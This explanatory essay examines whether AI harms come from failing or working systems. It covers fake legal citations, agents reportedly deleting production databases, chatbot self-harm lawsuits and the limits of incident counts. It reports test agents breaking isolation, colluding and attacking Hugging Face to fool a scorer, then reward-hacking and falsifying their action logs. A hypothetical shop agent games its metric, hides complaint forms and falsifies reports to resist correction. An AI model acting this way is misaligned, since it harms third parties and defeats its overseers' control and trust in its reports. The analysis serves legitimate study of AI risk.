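Court filings with invented citations are among the clearest failures of generative AI. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it produces convincing names and quotations for cases that do not exist or do not say what it claims. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, sanctioned lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* over alleged fake citations in their briefs. The May to July roundup has 11 records of false citations, quotations or other AI-related legal errors in court papers. They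 involve the large law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Britain's Crown Prosecution Service, and an Indian company law tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents.

The lawyers share the blame, because checking that a case exists takes minutes. As with Robert Williams's arrest, whether the software failed also depends on what its seller promised. The seller of a general chatbot that warns users about mistakes promises less than the seller of a legal research product. One of the 11 records concerns such a product, Westlaw's CoCounsel, which reportedly generated false quotations in a criminal case. People can also blame AI too quickly. According to a report carried by Newsroom America, a different incident tracker listed a court case as an AI failure although the lawyer denied using AI and the court never established that he had.

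Software agents can run commands on a computer, so they can do damage that a chatbot confined to answering questions cannot. On 24 April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reportedly deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS. It was supposed to be working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes before release. Two months earlier an agent had deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its snapshots, the saved copies normally used to restore it. Both deletions were failures because nobody had asked for them, although a company that gives an agent access to its live data and backups has also made a mistake.

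### Why chatbot self-harm cases are hard to sort

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced and romanticised a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death in November 2025. Whether the chatbot failed depends on what it was supposed to do. If its maker says that it steers people in danger towards help, then a chatbot that encouraged suicide failed. But people also use chatbots as companions because they are warm, agreeable and always available. A companion that harms a desperate person by agreeing with everything they say may be doing what that person asked of it.

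Another record shows both kinds of harm. A pseudonymous user customised ChatGPT as an "AI boyfriend" and spent more than 20 hours a week with it, growing dependent because the companion worked. The user then felt intense grief when the conversation reached a technical limit on its length and reset.

Cause is also hard to establish. Many of these records rest on lawsuits that no court has decided, and some of the people may have been in danger before they used the chatbot. Nobody can know what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently. OpenAI's systems flagged a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia, but the company allegedly did not alert the police. If so, the people in charge failed to act on a detection system that worked.

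Safeguards also make incidents harder to sort. When someone plans a stabbing with a chatbot's help, the chatbot does what the user wants but fails to refuse as its maker promised it would. The hand count puts these cases under working systems because the user got the help they sought. Counting them as failures would be just as defensible, but there are only a handful of them.

### What the records miss

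At most seven of the 365 records concern predictive AI. Three look like failures: a sepsis alert that nearly led to the wrong treatment for a dialysis patient, a CV-screening error at the US immigration agency, and a gambling company's risk model that did not flag a customer who later killed himself. Three involve systems that apparently worked: two targeted vulnerable gamblers, and one allegedly scored job applicants in secret. The seventh, in which Meta used AI to help choose which employees to lay off, is unclear.

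Seven cases are not enough to settle whether predictive AI harms people mostly by failing. They are also a poor guide to how much harm it does, because hospitals, employers and insurers use these tools on far more people than the records indicate. People who lose money to a fake Mark Carney know about it, but rejected applicants often never learn that an algorithm read their applications. The missing cases could include many failures and many working systems, so the records neither confirm nor refute the strong claim.

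Counting records also gives every incident the same weight. Two Florida households that scammers approached with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs each have their own record, while MIDAS or the Dutch benefits scandal, with tens of thousands of victims, can be a single record. The failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 disaster in Turkey is also a single record. If people affected were counted instead, a few large cases could determine the result.

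Where editors look also affects the totals. Atherton searched Kosovo's media for older cases, and 15 of the 148 records from May to July came from there. All 15 were political fakes or scams. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without the 15, the share of working systems in that batch falls from 61 to 56 per cent. He also collected a cluster of self-driving car incidents, which lowers the share of working systems. Stanford HAI says that coverage leans towards English-language media and highly visible incidents.

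Companies know of incidents that the public does not. OpenAI disclosed six in September 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*) and four more in October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini 2026) reports that the company called two of the October cases "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened. OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models, according to an Axios story discussed in *AI* (Parekh 2026). Many of these episodes probably harmed nobody and would not qualify as incidents, but if even a tenth qualified, they would outnumber all the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

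Weighting the count by severity would help if people could agree on severity. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well when compared with the ratings the reviewers settled on after discussion, though 0.31 is a low standard. The models did better at labelling cause, where all eight comfortably beat the human baseline. The tracker's figures for intentional harm are therefore more trustworthy than its severity scores, though 10 incidents are too few to be sure of either.

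The choice of categories also affects what the counts mean. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. An invented citation and an agent that escapes its operators' control would therefore both count as malfunctions, although the first happens because a system is not capable enough and the second requires a very capable one. A rise in malfunctions could mean that companies are selling worse software, or that their agents have become more capable of taking actions nobody requested.

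## How harm changes as systems become more capable

As AI improves, chatbots should invent fewer court cases. But harms that require a working system can grow, and a capable agent can do damage that a weaker one could not. How much this matters depends partly on how capable the systems are, and some critics of the industry think its products are much weaker than advertised.

### Is generative AI oversold too?

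Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book found that most AI that does not work as advertised is predictive AI. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, makes the same criticism of generative AI. They regard both the fear that AI will take over the world and the promise that it will replace doctors and teachers as hype. In their view, technology companies use that hype to justify taking people's data and replacing good jobs with worse ones.

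Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* opens at a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that intelligent machines will kill everyone. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call such estimates fantasy and say that they draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. One is Porcha Woodruff, who spent eleven hours in custody in Detroit while eight months pregnant because of a false face match. Others are schoolgirls whose classmates use apps to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Those apps work, so even *The AI Con* attributes some present harms to working products.

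Much of the book's case still holds after the progress of 2026. "AI" is still a loose label, so an agent's success at finding software flaws is not evidence that a hiring score works. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, where it already covered diverse problems. Companies also still oversell AI for some kinds of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check, but also reports that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

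The book's dismissal of dangerous autonomous systems has held up badly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. When some people on Bluesky called the story a marketing stunt, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models and had not noticed for several days. The columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but there is evidence beyond the columnist's word, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Companies profit from talk of powerful AI, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make them false.

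Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, written after the break-in, still argues that talk of superintelligent entities misdirects public concern. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender asks regulators to attend to harms in work, education, healthcare and the environment. That position is still defensible, since the break-in hurt far fewer people than the Dutch benefits scandal. But better AI will not remove all the harms on Bender's list. When a company replaces its translators with software, better software spares the customers bad translations, but the translators still lose their jobs.

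### Why a better system can do more damage

Safety researchers such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worry about systems that work very well towards the wrong goal. Raji and colleagues objected in 2022 that researchers with this worry assume AI works at all, but that assumption is more reasonable now.

Suppose an online shop wants satisfied customers. Satisfaction is hard to measure, so the shop tells a software agent to close as many complaints as possible. Solving a complaint takes ten minutes, while closing it unsolved takes one.

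1. A weak agent can only solve complaints. It closes six an hour, and six customers are satisfied, so the stated goal and the real one agree.
2. A better agent finds that it can close complaints without solving them. It closes 60 an hour and helps nobody. By the stated goal, its performance is ten times better.
3. A still more capable agent finds that customers reopen complaints and that managers may change its instructions. Either would lower its count, so it hides the complaint form and falsifies the managers' reports.

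The agent can cause harm without malice because it picks whatever raises the count. Greater ability gives it more ways to do so, including some the shop never thought to forbid. Russell argues more generally that a system will often push anything its objective leaves out to an extreme if that gains even a little more of what the objective includes. The third step worries safety researchers most, because the shop could easily correct a bad instruction if the agent let it.

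Judged by the stated objective, these harms come from systems that work, although the shop's owner would call them a disaster. Small examples already exist. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. ImpactPro, the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness, also had a badly chosen objective. But the argument mainly concerns future harm, because the worst outcomes require an agent that has power over many people and can resist correction.

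In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They also expect agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

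Safety researchers answer that a capable system might behave well in tests and misbehave only once it has more power. They call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem because testers can look for signs of it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

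OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents while testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but some got both and then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that no OpenAI customer data was affected.

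*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the fullest outside account. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The trouble usually began with agents whose exercises were impossible, which the designers of ExploitGym had not intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and OpenAI reports that exercises from this group made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed.

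Within hours the agents had a way to produce the required answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact confidential information. In its own account, OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions by the agents in the transcripts, but agrees that many of them kept going after they had the answers because of concern about the scorer.

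OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack in time. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after an internal alert on 19 July.

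The harm counts as failure-driven under this reference's test because OpenAI wanted the agents to do their exercises in isolation, and nothing would have happened to Hugging Face if they had. The agents also misunderstood how the scorer worked. If they had understood it, they would probably have submitted their answers and stopped, which would have been cheating but not a break-in.

But a weaker system could have failed in all these ways without hurting anyone. Given an impossible exercise, it would have given up or submitted a wrong answer. These agents, however, could find and use previously unknown flaws in other people's software. They were also trying to get a passing score, much as the shop's agent was trying to get complaints closed. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced it. Some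 agents also falsified records of their own actions, although METR found this in only about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and always on a small scale.

The break-in was therefore both a failure and a success, because the agents were skilled enough to attack another company once OpenAI's control of them failed. It supports Russell's argument that ability can make a bad objective more dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that humans will permanently lose control, since OpenAI began stopping the tests once it understood what was happening.

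### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, but they think companies, professions and regulators will take much longer to adapt. People will then have time to keep AI under control. The essay discusses arms races, in which competitors deploy AI with too little oversight, and four other kinds of risk:

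- Accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets and regulators to punish careless companies. Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence.
- Misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so the main defences have to be elsewhere, such as in email filters and web browsers.
- Misalignment. The system does what its design or instructions require, but they do not match what its developer or user intended.
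- Systemic risks. These include mass surveillance, job losses, inequality and the concentration of power.

They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" in the sense that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, and research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements could show whether it was going to hit. The break-in has shown that misaligned agents can do serious damage outside a laboratory, but whether they could cause a catastrophe is still uncertain.

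The essay argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks matter far more than catastrophic ones, because systemic risks come from "people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". Most of these harms, including mass surveillance and layoffs, depend on AI that works.

The essay keeps much of the 2024 book's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor still distrust impressive test scores, consider institutions as important as software, and use Epic's sepsis tool as a warning. The main change is that the essay gives most weight to the harm that powerful people and organisations will do with tools that work, whereas the book concentrates on tools that do not do what their sellers claim.

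This is partly because the two works cover different periods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that the *AI Snake Oil* project was about "present-day and near-term impacts" and that their new work concerns the medium-term future. The essay therefore does not retract the book, which does not forecast the most common harms of 2030.

### Can anyone count on slow adoption and human control?

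Critics doubt the essay's two main reassurances, that adoption will be slow and that people will stay in control. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment.

The evidence on adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" is old for such a fast-moving field. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that businesses would avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many costly mistakes. PocketOS probably did become more careful, but only after a coding agent had reportedly deleted its database.

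The break-in is a bigger problem for the essay, which locates AI's risks mainly in deployment, because the model most responsible was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. Narayanan and Kapoor used the paperclip robot to argue that a dangerous system would fail its early tests. These agents failed a test, but they harmed another company in the process. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

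Slow organisations can also delay safety measures. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. But when the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not realise what the agents were doing, and the tests resumed.

The essay does recommend controls that might have prevented the attack, such as giving software only the access it needs and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI has since tightened its isolation and monitoring. The break-in shows that a leading company lacked adequate controls, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

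In *The missing quadrant*, published in November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues concede a good deal to the critics. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. Their chart sorts people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable system and its effects on society. They place many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, among those who take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. Others see the obstacles but treat existing institutions as fixed. The "missing quadrant" is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

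Their main example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask how trials could become faster, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove the delay or that nothing can change. They take the same approach to safety, and consider alignment only one of several defences and resilience the most neglected.

This reply answers the charge of complacency better than the charge about control. In the 2025 essay, resilience means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. That would help the next company that agents attack, but it is less useful for deciding whether an AI company should run a dangerous test in the first place.

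### Which remedies fit which harms

Three proposed remedies each address only some harms. Critics who think AI is oversold want proof that a product works. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on defences against misuse, many of which would also work against misaligned agents. Russell's argument suggests limiting capable models until their makers can show that those models are under control.

| Harm | Proof that the product works | Defences against misuse | Limits on capable models |
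|---|---|---|---|
| A sepsis alert that misses most cases | Helps | No help | No help |
| Deepfake investment adverts | No help | Helps | Little help, as the tools are already widespread |
| The Hugging Face break-in | Helps if the tests cover containment | Helps | Helps |
| Face recognition used against peaceful protesters | No help | Little help, as the user is the government | No help |

Requiring proof that a product works would have caught Epic's original sepsis model but would not stop deepfake fraud, since a good video generator would pass. For agents, testers would need to check that the system does the task and nothing else.

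Defences against misuse do not depend on knowing who is attacking. Stronger security at Hugging Face would protect it from criminals as well as from stray agents. But limits on capable models can deprive defenders of the tools they need. Platformer reports that Hugging Face had to fight the attack with Chinese models, because the Trump administration had made American companies restrict their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of this problem in 2025. Open models also carry a risk, because a developer cannot take one back once criminals have a copy.

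Limits would have been the most direct way to prevent the break-in. Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the main model and delayed some of its most advanced training. The company's safety framework calls for halting development if a model reaches a "critical" level of hacking ability before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts thought these agents had reached that level.

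Limits across the whole industry are harder to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that costs keep falling. They add that if only a few companies are allowed to build such models, a flaw in one could affect every product that relies on it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. A limit at one company may therefore gain only a little time, though that could be enough to fix a test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that if they are wrong about AI, policies such as encouraging open models would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

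None of the three remedies does much to prevent harm when a lawful operator uses an accurate system for harmful aims. Preventing that harm requires rules about what governments, insurers and employers may do with AI that works. Maryland rejected Allstate's pricing plan as discriminatory, and a more accurate model would not have resolved that objection.
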